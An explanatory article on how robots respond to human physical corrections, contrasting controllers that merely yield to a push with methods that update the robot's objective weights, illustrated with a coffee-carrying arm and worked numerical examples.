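# Human corrections to robots: overriding the current action or updating the objective

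## What a correction to a robot is, and what it can change

A correction is something a person does or says to a robot because it is carrying out a task differently from how the person wants. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table to someone. The arm keeps the cup upright and heads for the right place, but it travels half a metre above the tabletop, and the person would like it lower, where a spill would do less damage. The person pushes the arm down. The arm can give way while the person presses on it and then rise again, or the robot's software can treat the push as evidence of how this person likes coffee carried and plan differently from then on.

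*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same example and gives two reasons why someone might step in. The robot may be doing the task wrong, such as tilting the cup so far that the coffee will spill, or it may be doing the task competently but not the way the person prefers, such as carrying the cup too high. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) adds that people also intervene before anything has gone wrong, because they expect the robot to fail. Accidentally bumping the arm with an elbow is not a correction, although the sensors in the arm's joints may register much the same force.

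A push gives the robot less information than a full demonstration, in which the person guides the arm through the whole task. A downward push indicates only that the lower path is better than the one the arm was on. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) distinguishes this comparison from the stronger assumption that the corrected behaviour is the person's ideal. Someone who pushes the cup down by ten centimetres may have wanted twenty but got tired of pushing.

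### How weights become a path

The trajectory is the path that the robot plans or follows from start to goal. A feature is a measurable aspect of the behaviour, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt, or its distance from a laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives two features that might matter to someone waiting for coffee, staying away from electronics and staying close to the table, and observes that people rarely mention such things when they ask a robot to fetch something. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. The objective, which researchers also call the reward function, is the robot's numerical measure of how good a way of doing the task is. In the simplest and most common form it is a weighted sum:

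$$R(\xi) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_N \Phi_N(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\Phi_i(\xi)$ is the total amount of feature $i$ along that trajectory, and $\theta_i$ is the weight on that feature. A negative weight makes the feature something to avoid.

A planner is the program that searches for the trajectory with the highest score. In an example with made-up numbers, it compares two paths for the cup on two features, directness and closeness to the table, each ranging from 0 to 1. The weight on directness stays at 1.

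| Path | Directness | Closeness to table | Score if closeness has weight 0.2 | Score if closeness has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and straight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Low, with a detour | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.40 |

The planner sends the cup along the high path when the weight on closeness is 0.2 and along the low path when it is 1. It switches paths at 0.5, so raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would change the objective but not the arm's motion.

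A real planner generates its path rather than choosing between two ready-made ones. The trajectory optimisers described in *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) start from one simple path, commonly a straight line, and keep adjusting it to improve its score, for instance by smoothing it and moving it away from obstacles. If the weights change while the arm is moving, the planner can run again from the arm's current position.

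The weights in the robot's software are an estimate of the true weights, which Losey and colleagues treat as something only the person has. They note that the true weights vary by person, by task, and even from day to day. In the table's terms, the robot starts with a weight of 0.2 for closeness, while the person who pushes the cup down has a weight above 0.5. The robot can't tell from the push whether that weight is 0.6 or 6.

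Losey and colleagues reason that if the robot's path is wrong, its objective must be wrong too, because the path is the best one under that objective. Learning from pushes depends on this inference. For the cup, it holds only if the height came from the plan. If a motor is weak, or the camera has misjudged where the tabletop is, the person may push just as hard, but no change of weights would help. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for robots that learn the unstated requirements of the place they work in, guards against this confusion by recording whether a motion succeeded separately from whether the chosen action was acceptable. A failed movement then doesn't count for or against any guess about what the person wants.

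### What the push can change

From the least lasting effect to the most lasting, a push on the arm could change any of the following.

1. The arm's position while the hand is on it. A compliant controller, which makes the arm behave like a spring attached to the planned path, lets the person press the cup down and pulls it back up on release.

2. The next stretch of this trajectory. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, bend a segment of the planned path just ahead of the arm, so that the cup stays low for a while after the person lets go. After a fixed interval the path rejoins the original one and the cup climbs back to its old height.

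3. The rest of this task. The push raises the weight on closeness to the table, the planner produces a new path, and the cup stays low all the way to the goal. The difference from a bent path shows if the route crosses a second table. A robot with a new weight will move closer to that table too, as Losey and colleagues point out, whereas a bend made over the first table has no bearing on the second.

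4. Later runs of the task. For this the robot has to keep the new weights after the job ends. In the scheme of Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, the robot proposes a trajectory, the user may improve it a little, for example by moving one point on it, and the software adjusts the weights before the next proposal. Tomorrow's coffee then travels low from the start.

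5. Other tasks and other users. The same weight could govern how the robot carries soup, or how it serves the person's flatmate. Jain and colleagues observe that people may share a preference about trajectories, or that it may vary between users, tasks and surroundings. The push itself does not settle which is the case.

On a shared robot, one person's corrections can affect other people without anyone deciding they should. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) considers robots that learn from successive users through a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its actions. Some users take over completely when they dislike what the robot is doing, and others only nudge it. If a nudge moves the arm 30 per cent of the way towards the user's own choice, the recorded motion is still 70 per cent the robot's, and that part reflects what earlier users taught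 it. So if the first user likes the cup low, and a flatmate who likes it high lifts the arm only slightly, the robot trains on a motion that still contains much of the first user's preference.

### Override and update

The springy arm and the bent stretch of path are overrides, which change the current motion but not the objective. Keeping the cup low because of a new weight requires an update, which changes the objective or whatever else determines the robot's later behaviour. Effects on the rest of the task, on later runs, and on other tasks and users all come from updates, and they differ in how long the change lasts and where the robot uses it.

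How long a correction affects the robot's motion is a poor guide to whether it overrode the current action or updated the objective. A person can keep the cup low for a whole trip by holding it down, but if this is purely an override, they will have to do it again the next day. If a weight in the robot's objective changes one second before the cup arrives, that is still an update, even though it makes almost no difference to this trip.

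The definition includes "whatever else" because many robots have no explicit list of weights. A robot that runs on a neural-network policy may update by changing the network's parameters. Another may store the sentence "carry coffee low" and consult it before each job. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, says that feedback can revise the robot's estimate of its own progress, its next action, or a rule that it keeps for later use. Revising the next action is an override, and revising the rule is an update. Revising the estimate of progress is also an override, though less obviously. If the person says "you haven't put it down yet", the robot's behaviour changes, but its measure of a good delivery stays the same.

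A robot can respond to the same correction by changing only its current action or by also updating its estimate of what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take the case of someone who switches a robot off in a panic. The robot can simply stop, or it can also infer that whatever it was about to do is very bad by the person's standards and avoid it next time. They hold that a push, too, should both change the robot's current behaviour and inform it about the person's preferences in general. Most earlier work on corrections changed the robot's trajectory but not its reward function. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, say that robots traditionally treat contact as a disturbance and then resume their original behaviour.

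Even when a correction updates the robot's objective, the person must still be able to override the current action by pushing the arm, at least for safety. Losey and colleagues use a compliant controller to follow the path computed from the new weights.

### How far a correction reaches

The reach of a correction is the set of later situations to which the robot applies it. For a robot that receives yes-or-no verdicts on its actions, Zhang and colleagues define the reach of a verdict as the set of later situation-action pairs for which it changes the robot's prediction of whether the action is acceptable. An override has almost no reach, but an update always has some, whether or not its designer considered it, because a new weight affects every job in which the planner uses it.

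How the features are defined matters here as much as how they are weighted. If the feature is "height above this table", increasing its weight does nothing when the robot crosses the kitchen counter. If the feature is "height above whatever surface is below", the same push lowers the cup over both the table and the counter. If the robot has no feature for height, no change of weights can represent what the person meant.

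A robot can misjudge a correction's reach by over-generalizing, which is applying the correction where the person did not mean it to apply, or by under-generalizing, which is failing to apply it where they did. Suppose a person pushes the robot's arm down because they want an open cup of hot coffee kept low. A robot that over-generalizes also carries a bag of shopping low, dragging it through the plates. A robot that under-generalizes brings tea in the same cup the next morning, half a metre above the table, and the person has to push the arm down again.

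A robot can make the same two errors when generalizing from one person to another. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), on healthcare robots in family homes, warns against letting one member's preferences or commands interfere with another's. If the flatmate never minded a high cup and now gets a low one, the robot has over-generalized across users, even if it guessed the first person's preference correctly.

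Spoken corrections have the same difficulty. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and the person says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop, or away from the edge. Both rules explain the objection, and they disagree about that spot only if someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table, because the spot is then still near the edge but no longer near the laptop.

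### From a push to a belief about the weights

The robot cannot observe the person's weights directly, but it can hold a belief about them, meaning a probability for each set of weights the person might have. After an observation such as a push, the robot updates this belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the push would be if that candidate were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Candidates that better predict the push gain probability, and the others lose it.

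In the cup example, suppose the robot considers only two possible weights on closeness to the table, 0.2 and 1, and initially gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Suppose a person with the higher weight would push a high cup down 60 per cent of the time, and a person with the lower weight would do so only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps by mistake. After one downward push, the robot multiplies each weight's initial probability by the chance of that push, which gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for the higher weight and 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for the lower. Dividing by their sum gives the higher weight a probability of 60 per cent. The average weight rises from 0.36 to 0.68, past the 0.5 above which the low path scores better, so a planner that scores paths by the average weight will bring the cup down.

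The figures of 60 and 10 per cent come from a model of how people behave, so they are only as good as that model. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person usually picks the input that leads to better behaviour by their own objective, and they include a number for how reliably the person does so. If the model treated people as perfectly reliable, a single push would permanently rule out every weight below 0.5, even if the push was a mistake. Because the model allows for error, later pushes can correct a mistaken one.

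Bayes' rule cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same thing. A person who wants drinks kept away from the laptop and a person who wants them kept away from the edge would both object to the glass. If they are equally likely to object, "Not there" multiplies the probability of both rules by the same factor. The odds between the rules stay the same until the robot encounters a table where the two rules disagree.

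## Yielding to a push without changing the objective

A controller is the program that turns a planned path into motor commands, often a thousand times a second. It responds to a push on the arm long before a slower program could work out why the person pushed. In the university lecture *Sources of human feedback*, Bajcsy shows that a controller can reject the force, go limp, or behave like a spring. In each case the robot resumes its original behaviour when the person lets go.

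A controller that rejects the force increases the motors' torque until the arm is back on its path, as it would if the cup were heavier than expected. A person pushing to lower the coffee feels the arm push back. This response makes sense if the robot is the expert and the push is a disturbance, which is the assumption Losey and colleagues describe.

The robot can also stop. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a study of how people touch a simulated robot, includes a scenario in which the robot moves a blue ball towards the wrong mat, a red one. The arm halts when the participant touches it, which prevents the mistake but doesn't get the ball to the right mat.

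If the arm goes limp, its motors supply only enough torque to hold up its own weight, a mode engineers call gravity compensation. The person can then move the cup anywhere with little effort, but has to do the whole delivery by hand because the robot doesn't help. Losey and colleagues mention two other reactions from earlier work, in which the arm moves in the direction of the push or keeps to its path but changes the timing.

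### Impedance control

The springy arm in the coffee example runs on impedance control, a method that Hogan proposed in 1985 and that combines a spring with a shock absorber. Losey and colleagues call it the most common way for robots to respond to physical contact. For movement along one line, such as the cup's height, the controller applies the force

$$f = k\,(x_d - x) + b\,(\dot{x}_d - \dot{x})$$

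Here $x_d$ is the cup's planned position at this moment, $x$ is its actual position, and the dots mark velocities. The stiffness $k$ sets how strongly the arm pulls towards the planned position, and the damping $b$ sets how strongly it resists moving faster or slower than planned.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, the damping is 40 newton-seconds per metre, and the arm with its cup responds like a 2-kilogram mass. The planned path is level. Someone presses the cup down and holds it 10 centimetres below the path. The position error is 0.1 metres, so the arm pushes upwards with 200 × 0.1 = 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. The cup is neither rising nor falling, so the damping term is zero.

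When the person lets go, nothing opposes the 20 newtons and the arm accelerates upwards. About 0.17 seconds later it is halfway back and rising at 0.3 metres per second. The stiffness term now gives 10 newtons upwards and the damping term about 12 newtons downwards, so the arm is slowing. Half a second after release the cup is within half a centimetre of its old height.

The arm springs back because the push did not change $x_d$. The formula contains only current positions and velocities, so once the cup is back on the path, the controller is in the same state as if nobody had touched it.

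At one extreme of this formula, the arm rejects the force. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, pressing the cup down by 10 centimetres would take 200 newtons, which would feel to most people like pushing on a wall. At the other extreme, stiffness and damping are both zero and the arm goes limp.

The resistance also lets the person feel where the robot is trying to go. Losey and colleagues rely on this even in a robot that learns from pushes. After each push, their software replans the path from the start of the task rather than from the arm's current position. If the plan always began wherever the person had pushed the arm, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell whether more corrections were needed.

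### Bending the next stretch of the path

With impedance control alone, keeping the cup low means holding it low. Losey and O'Malley reduced this effort by letting the push move $x_d$ as well. Their software treats the next stretch of the planned path, about a second long, as a list of closely spaced points, and shifts each of them:

$$\tilde{\gamma} = \gamma + \mu\,\delta\,H f_h$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the list of planned positions, $\tilde{\gamma}$ is the bent path, $f_h$ is the person's force, and $\delta$ is the time between neighbouring points. $H$ is a list with one number per point that sets the shape of the bend. The designer chooses $\mu$, which sets how far the path bends for a given push.

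The shape $H$ comes from a trade-off. If $V$ is the list of shifts, the software looks for the $V$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-V^\top F + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,V^\top R\,V$$

The first term rewards shifts in the direction of the push. $F$ is the force the robot expects at each point, and Losey and O'Malley assume that the person will keep pushing as they are now. They cite an earlier experiment in which simple predictions of this kind worked better than complex ones, and users preferred them. The second term penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people keep jerk low when they reach for things. The smoothing matrix $R$ measures jerk, and the constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Only $R$ links the shift at one point to the shift at the next.

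The first two and last two points must stay in place. The bent stretch therefore joins the old path at the same position and speed, and the person feels no jolt at either end. The best shape under these conditions depends only on the number of points, so the software can compute $H$ once, before the task starts.

In one of their simulations, a person pushes with a force of 1 newton for one second. The points are a hundredth of a second apart and $\mu$ is 1, so each step shifts the stretch by about a centimetre. The shifts accumulate while the push lasts, and the path has rejoined the original one second after the push ends. If a bend would take the arm into a known obstacle or past a joint limit, the software can discard it and keep the previous path.

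Losey and O'Malley tested this on ten people, who held the handle of a wrist exoskeleton and steered a cursor round a circle. The robot could follow the circle by itself, but it had no information about two obstacles in the way. Each person did the task with impedance control alone and with path bending added.

| Average per trial | Impedance control | With path bending | Significant difference? |
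|---|---|---|---|
| Torque the person applied | 4.64 Nm | 2.25 Nm | Yes |
| Share of the time spent pushing | 57.9% | 20.8% | Yes |
| Share of the time touching an obstacle | 0.71% | 1.41% | No |
| Tracking error away from obstacles | 0.016 rad | 0.027 rad | No (p = 0.073) |

Path bending saved a lot of effort. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because both accuracy measures were worse with bending and ten participants are too few to conclude that the differences are zero. Movements were smoother with bending. Some participants said they would have preferred a stiffer arm, perhaps because both the arm and the path were yielding.

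### The cup and the laptop

Bending the path helps with the stretch that the person is pushing on. Losey and colleagues used a simulation to compare it with changing the objective. The robot, a point moving in a plane, carries a cup of coffee in a straight line over the person's laptop. It can consider two features, path length and the laptop, but at first only length counts. The simulated person wants the coffee kept away from the laptop and guides the robot back to the preferred path whenever it strays too far.

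Both robots first bend the planned path in the direction of the push. The deforming robot adopts the bent path as its new plan. The learning robot compares the bent path with its old one, adjusts the weight its objective gives the laptop to match the difference, and then plans a new path from start to goal.

The deforming robot's path improves a little with each push, mostly near the place where the person pushed. Losey and colleagues plot it after one, three, five and seven pushes, and the changes remain local throughout. After four pushes, the learning robot goes round the laptop by itself and follows the preferred path to the end. Learning took fewer corrections and less effort overall. (One sentence in the paper gives the effort result the other way round, but the figure caption and the conclusion both have learning as the easier.)

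The deforming robot never learns why it was pushed, so the seven pushes would be no help if someone moved the laptop.

The simulation favours learning in one respect, because the simulated person cares about exactly the features the robot can consider. Losey and colleagues also compared learning with plain impedance control in a study with people and a real arm, and learning again reduced the effort. That study favours learning in the same way, since the researchers told participants which behaviour to aim for.

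### Changing the whole path in one go

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, developed a method between these two. The robot describes its planned path by a short list of numbers, or parameters, $p$, and each push changes them according to

$$\dot{p} = \alpha\,J^\top u_h$$

where $u_h$ is the push, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $J$ gives the distance and direction in which the currently planned position would move if each parameter changed slightly. A parameter therefore changes most if changing it would move the arm the way the person is pushing. The full rule has a similar term for velocity, so a push can also alter the timing.

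The effect of a push depends on which parameters the designer chose. If they are points on the path, a push moves only the nearby points, but if they describe the path as a whole, one push changes all of it. In one simulation, a robot makes a circular stirring motion, and the parameters include the circle's radius and centre. A rightward push at the rightmost point increases the radius and moves the centre to the right, because either change would move that point to the right. A leftward push at the leftmost point then increases the radius again but moves the centre back, so the circle ends up larger but in the same place.

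If the robot keeps the larger circle for its next stirring job, it has made a limited update. Its path has changed, but it still has no objective that explains why a wider circle is better.

Twelve people compared the 2019 method with path bending and with a robot that handed over control on contact and then returned to its path. When the path was wrong, whether by a little or a lot, the 2019 method had the lowest cost, the shortest time spent pushing and the smoothest movement. When the path was right but the timing was wrong, its cost and pushing time were no better than those of the robot that handed over control. One participant found that "changing the speed of the robot was difficult".

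The same participants rated the path-bending robot as very tiring to correct. It averaged 1.4 on a seven-point scale where higher meant less effort, while the robot that handed over control averaged 4.9. Path bending had halved the torque in the earlier study, but that study compared it with a spring that resisted the whole time. Path bending saves effort compared with a stiff arm, but apparently not compared with one that gives way completely.

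### When an override is the right response

A robot should yield to an accidental knock and then carry on with its task, and many deliberate pushes call for the same response. For example, someone reaching for the salt may push the arm aside for two seconds. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) describes a robot taking a computer apart that can't see that a neighbouring component is in its way as it removes a memory module. A brief push steers it clear. The robot's objective was fine, but its information about the scene was incomplete. If it responded by giving more weight to avoiding components, it might keep steering wide of ones that aren't in its way.

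A person may also push the robot to make a temporary exception. Someone who likes the cup low might lift it over a painting drying on the table. This push expresses a real preference, but the force sensors could register the same push if the person had permanently changed their mind about cup height.

The 2019 simulations by Losey and O'Malley add a case where the robot cannot represent the reason for the push. Their robot has a parameter for its distance from a hot stove but none for its distance from the person. When the simulated person pushes it away from their body, the robot treats the push as a correction about the stove. When the person's wish for space matters enough, a robot that learns from the push does worse than one that hands over control and learns nothing.

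In an emergency the robot should override its plan, but behaving like a spring can be the wrong way to do so. Suppose the arm has trapped someone's hand against the table while the planned path continues downwards. Under impedance control, the gap between $x_d$ and $x$ widens as the plan moves on, so the arm presses harder. Stopping the plan or going limp is safer. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) makes the related point that a robot that looks compliant can still cause harm through its speed, inertia or stored elastic energy. In the coffee example, the arm held 10 centimetres down stores one joule, and an arm ten times as stiff would store ten.

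### Telling a bump from a correction

Most systems first detect that something is touching the arm. The software uses a model of the arm's mass and motion to predict the torque each joint should need. The difference between the measured and the predicted torque is the residual, and a large one suggests an outside force. Song and colleagues combine the residuals from all the joints into one number, smooth it over time, and declare a contact when it stays above a threshold for several samples in a row. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses the same kind of residual. The method needs no touch sensors but does need an accurate model of the arm, because an error in the predicted friction also produces a residual. Locating the contact on the arm requires further assumptions, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

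The residual doesn't show whether the person meant to push. The simplest test is to ignore forces that are too weak or too brief. Losey and O'Malley recommend this, and in their experiment they filtered the force and let it bend the path only above a minimum. The test screens out light knocks, but it also misses a quick deliberate tap and accepts the force of someone leaning on the arm while talking.

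*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) divides contact handling into detection, recognition and reaction, and includes whether a contact was intentional among the things a robot may need to recognise. Its own classifiers instead distinguish contact with a person from contact with an object. That distinction matters for safety, but it doesn't show whether a person touched the arm to correct it or by accident.

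*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) measures energy instead of force. For each direction of movement, the software adds up the energy the person puts into the arm, lets it drain away over time, and converts the total into an index of intention between 0 and 1. As the index changes, the software adjusts the arm's stiffness so that the person can move it more easily. Once the index passes a threshold, the software stores a new point that the path must go through and leaves distant parts of the path unchanged. Energy from a steady push builds up, but energy from a brief knock should drain away before the index reaches the threshold. The energy drains faster where the original demonstrations of the task varied more, which leaves the person less time to make a correction there. Visitors who tried the system at a trade fair readily used touch for small adjustments, but Knauer and colleagues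 did not measure there how often the software mistook accidental contact for a correction.

Song and colleagues go further in interpreting the push. A neural network sorts each contact into one of five requests: guide the arm this way, keep a wider margin, slow down, stop, or switch to the other target. It scored 0.904 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed cases and false alarms and weights every category equally. The network has no category for unintended contact, so it classifies any bump that is strong and long enough to count as contact as one of the five requests. The score therefore applies to pushes that people intended.

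### Yielding and learning as separate layers

A robot can yield to a push without first deciding whether it was deliberate. In the learning robot of Losey and colleagues, the impedance controller yields to every push, regardless of how the learning software interprets it. If the objective's weights never change, their method reduces to impedance control. If the robot adopts the bent path as its plan with the weights still fixed, the method reduces to path bending.

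The two layers can run at different speeds. In the stirring simulation, planning a new best path took about 86 milliseconds, during which a controller that issues a thousand commands a second would send 86 of them. A person pushing on the arm needs it to yield sooner than that. The slower layer can also bend the future part of the planned path without making the arm unstable because, as Losey and O'Malley point out, the stability of an impedance controller doesn't depend on that part.

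Separate layers can also have separate thresholds. In the wrist experiment the spring responded to any force, but only a force that passed the filter could bend the path. The same arrangement suits a robot that learns, because yielding to a bump from an elbow makes the cup dip for half a second, whereas changing a weight in response to the bump affects the rest of the trip and perhaps later ones. A designer can therefore let the arm yield to almost anything and require much stronger evidence before the objective changes. The robot could even wait until the coffee is on the table to decide whether to change the objective, though the cup would rise again in the meantime and the person might have to keep pushing.

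## Updating the objective from a push during the task

The slower layer, which changes the objective, originated in the method that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017. The same four researchers published a fuller version in 2021 (Losey and colleagues). *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lists later methods that track the robot's uncertainty about the weights, change only one weight at a time, test whether any known feature explains a push, cope better with inaccurate pushes, or combine pushes with demonstrations and rankings.

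### The weights as a hidden state

Bajcsy and colleagues define the state as the positions and speeds of the arm's joints together with the weights in the person's objective. The robot can't observe the weights directly, so it treats a push as evidence about them.

Researchers call a problem of this form a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Something acts step by step, each action changes the state and earns a reward, and the choice of action has to rest on a belief about whatever is hidden. Here the robot's actions are its motor torques $u_r$. The person adds torques $u_h$ by pushing, and the arm moves according to the sum of the two. The reward at each moment is

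$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

The first term is the weighted sum of the features at that moment. The second subtracts a penalty whenever the person has to push, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Without the penalty, a robot that made the person hold the cup down for the whole trip would score as well as one that carried it low unaided.

Solving the POMDP would give the best possible response to any push. Older controllers that treat pushes as random disturbances also fit this scheme. According to Losey and colleagues, they amount to a model in which the probability of a push does not depend on the weights, so a push leaves the robot's belief unchanged.

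### How the model's person chooses a push

For the robot to learn anything, the likelihood of a push has to depend on the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues model the person as Jeon and colleagues do, as someone who usually but not always picks the better input by their own objective. For a push, the model takes this form:

$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) = \frac{e^{Q(x,\,u_r+u_h;\,\theta)}}{\int e^{Q(x,\,u_r+\tilde u_h;\,\theta)}\,d\tilde u_h}$$

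Here $x$ is the arm's current position and velocity. $Q$ is the total reward from now on, under the weights $\theta$, if the arm receives this push and then moves in the best way for those weights. The denominator adds up the same expression over all possible pushes so the probabilities sum to one.

As a made-up example, suppose a person's weight on closeness to the table is 1, and $Q$ is 2 for pressing the cup down, 1 for leaving it alone and 0 for lifting it. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so under the model this person presses down 67 per cent of the time, does nothing 24 per cent of the time and lifts the cup 9 per cent of the time. The choice matters less to someone with a weight of 0.2, so suppose the values are 0.8, 1 and 0.6. That person presses down 33 per cent of the time. One downward push therefore about doubles the odds that the weight is 1 rather than 0.2.

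Cognitive scientists already used formulas of this kind to describe human choices, and researchers had used them to infer objectives from demonstrations. The formula has a weakness when applied to pushes, because $Q$ is calculated as if the robot will behave perfectly afterwards, which means learning the person's true weights immediately. Someone who has noticed that the robot learns slowly might push the cup lower than they want it, to compensate. The formula doesn't account for this, so the robot would end up with too high a weight.

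### Making it fast enough

Exact solutions take too long to compute while a person is pushing the arm. Losey and colleagues need a response within a millisecond to a second, but they cite work in which recent solvers did not reach an exact answer within a second on a toy problem with only four state variables. The state of a seven-joint arm consists of seven positions, seven speeds and one number for each unknown weight.

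Losey and colleagues simplify the problem by having the robot plan as though it will know the true weights at the next moment. This splits the problem into two easier ones, estimating the weights and planning the best motion for the current estimate. Because the robot plans as though it is about to know the weights, it never experiments to learn them, for example by lowering the cup slightly to find out whether the person stops pushing. It also plans without counting on help from the person, which Losey and colleagues regard as desirable.

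The robot also keeps a single best guess at the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. If its belief is split 60 to 40 between two sets of weights, it keeps only the more likely one. The guess doesn't record how sure the robot should be, so a weight based on one push looks the same as one based on fifty.

Finally, the robot plans a single path from start to goal, although the POMDP requires a full policy, with a best action for every position the arm could be in. If the person pushes the arm off the path, the robot has no plan for the new position and relies on the impedance controller to bring the arm back.

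### From a force to an intended trajectory

The formula for choosing a push still needs $Q$ for every candidate set of weights, and each $Q$ is a planning problem of its own. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by first converting the push into an intended trajectory, the path that the person would apparently have preferred. They do this with the path-bending method of Losey and O'Malley:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

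In this formula $\xi_r$ is the planned path, $\xi_h$ is the intended one, and $\mu$ again scales the bend. $U_h$ lists one force for each point on the path, equal to the measured force at the arm's current point and zero everywhere else. The matrix $A$ has the same role as the smoothing matrix $R$ in the earlier formula.

In the 2021 experiments, $A$ penalised changes in velocity, so the shift is largest at the pushed point and shrinks linearly to zero at the start and the goal. If a push halfway through the trip lowers the cup by 10 centimetres at that point, the intended trajectory is 5 centimetres lower at one quarter and three quarters of the way along. The 2017 version penalised changes in acceleration, which gives a rounder bend.

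This path is only a guess at what the person intends, and the person never sees it. Someone who wants the cup low all the way would not choose a path that starts rising again as soon as it has passed their hand. The mismatch is acceptable because the robot only compares the path's features with those of its plan and does not follow the path itself. The comparison comes out right as long as the path is closer to the table overall than the plan is.

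With paths in place of forces, the model of the person becomes

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

where $\Phi$ again stands for the feature totals along a path. The penalty on effort has become a penalty on distance from the plan, since a harder push bends the path further. To turn this expression into a probability, the software would have to divide it by a sum over every path the person might have preferred. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that sum from the robot's current path alone, using Laplace's method, which replaces an integral with an estimate made around one point. The result is

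$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \approx e^{\theta\cdot(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

A set of weights is now more plausible the higher it scores the intended path relative to the planned one. The approximation should be most accurate for weights close to the robot's current estimate, because the planned path is the best path only under those weights.

### The update rule

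The robot also needs a starting point. Bajcsy and colleagues give it an initial estimate $\hat\theta^0$ and assume that the true weights lie around it in a bell curve whose spread depends on a constant $\alpha$. The most probable weights after a series of pushes are then the ones that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{pushes}} \theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta^0 \rVert^2$$

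The sum pulls the weights in whatever direction favours the intended paths, and the last term holds them near the starting point. With a single weight and a single push that raises the feature by $d$, the expression is $\theta d - (\theta - \hat\theta^0)^2 / 2\alpha$. Its slope is zero when $\theta = \hat\theta^0 + \alpha d$. The same calculation for all the weights together gives the rule

$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \alpha \times (\text{features of intended path} - \text{features of planned path})$$

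The constant $\alpha$ is thus the step size. A designer who chooses a large $\alpha$ in effect assumes that the robot's initial weights may be far from the true weights.

This example of an update uses invented numbers. As the cup moves along its high path, the person presses it down and also twists the robot's wrist a little, so the intended trajectory is 0.4 closer to the table and has 0.15 more tilt. The step size is 0.5. The robot starts with a weight of 0.2 on closeness and −0.5 on tilt. The negative weight means it avoids tilting the cup.

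| Feature | Planned path | Intended path | Difference | Difference × 0.5 | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.200 | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Cup tilt | 0.00 | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.075 | −0.50 | −0.425 |

Both weights have changed, and the robot replans with the new ones. Suppose it can choose only between the two paths from the earlier example, and both keep the cup level. With a weight of 0.4 on closeness, the high path scores 0.98 and the low one 0.92, so the arm stays on the high path. When the person pushes again in the same way, the weight on closeness rises to 0.6. The low path now scores 1.08 and the high one 1.02, so the arm lowers the cup. A planner that adjusts its path gradually would probably have lowered the cup somewhat after the first push.

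The person is satisfied and stops pushing. The weight stays at 0.6 even if the weight that matches their preference is much higher, because the robot learns only while its path is bad enough for someone to intervene. The penalty on tilt has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.35, which the person never asked for, so the planner is now more likely to tilt the cup when doing so saves distance. To address this, Losey and colleagues tried changing only one weight per push.

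The algorithm runs the update at every time step while the person pushes and treats each step as an independent observation. Someone who leans on the arm for two seconds therefore teaches it more than someone who gives it a quick shove, even if both want the same thing. Losey and colleagues cite a 2021 extension by Li and others that handles related pushes.

When nobody is pushing, the intended path equals the planned one, so the weights don't change. The robot therefore learns nothing from a person who watches the cup move for ten seconds without intervening, even though that person is presumably fairly content with the motion. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* tests a way to learn from periods without intervention, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised an arm picking up and placing objects. The method assumes that the person sees the robot's motion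 as getting steadily worse until they step in. Adding this assumption to a comparison of the corrected motion with the motion it replaced gave the best estimates of the person's goal, but the gain over the comparison alone was not statistically significant. The period before a correction was more useful for predicting when the person would intervene.

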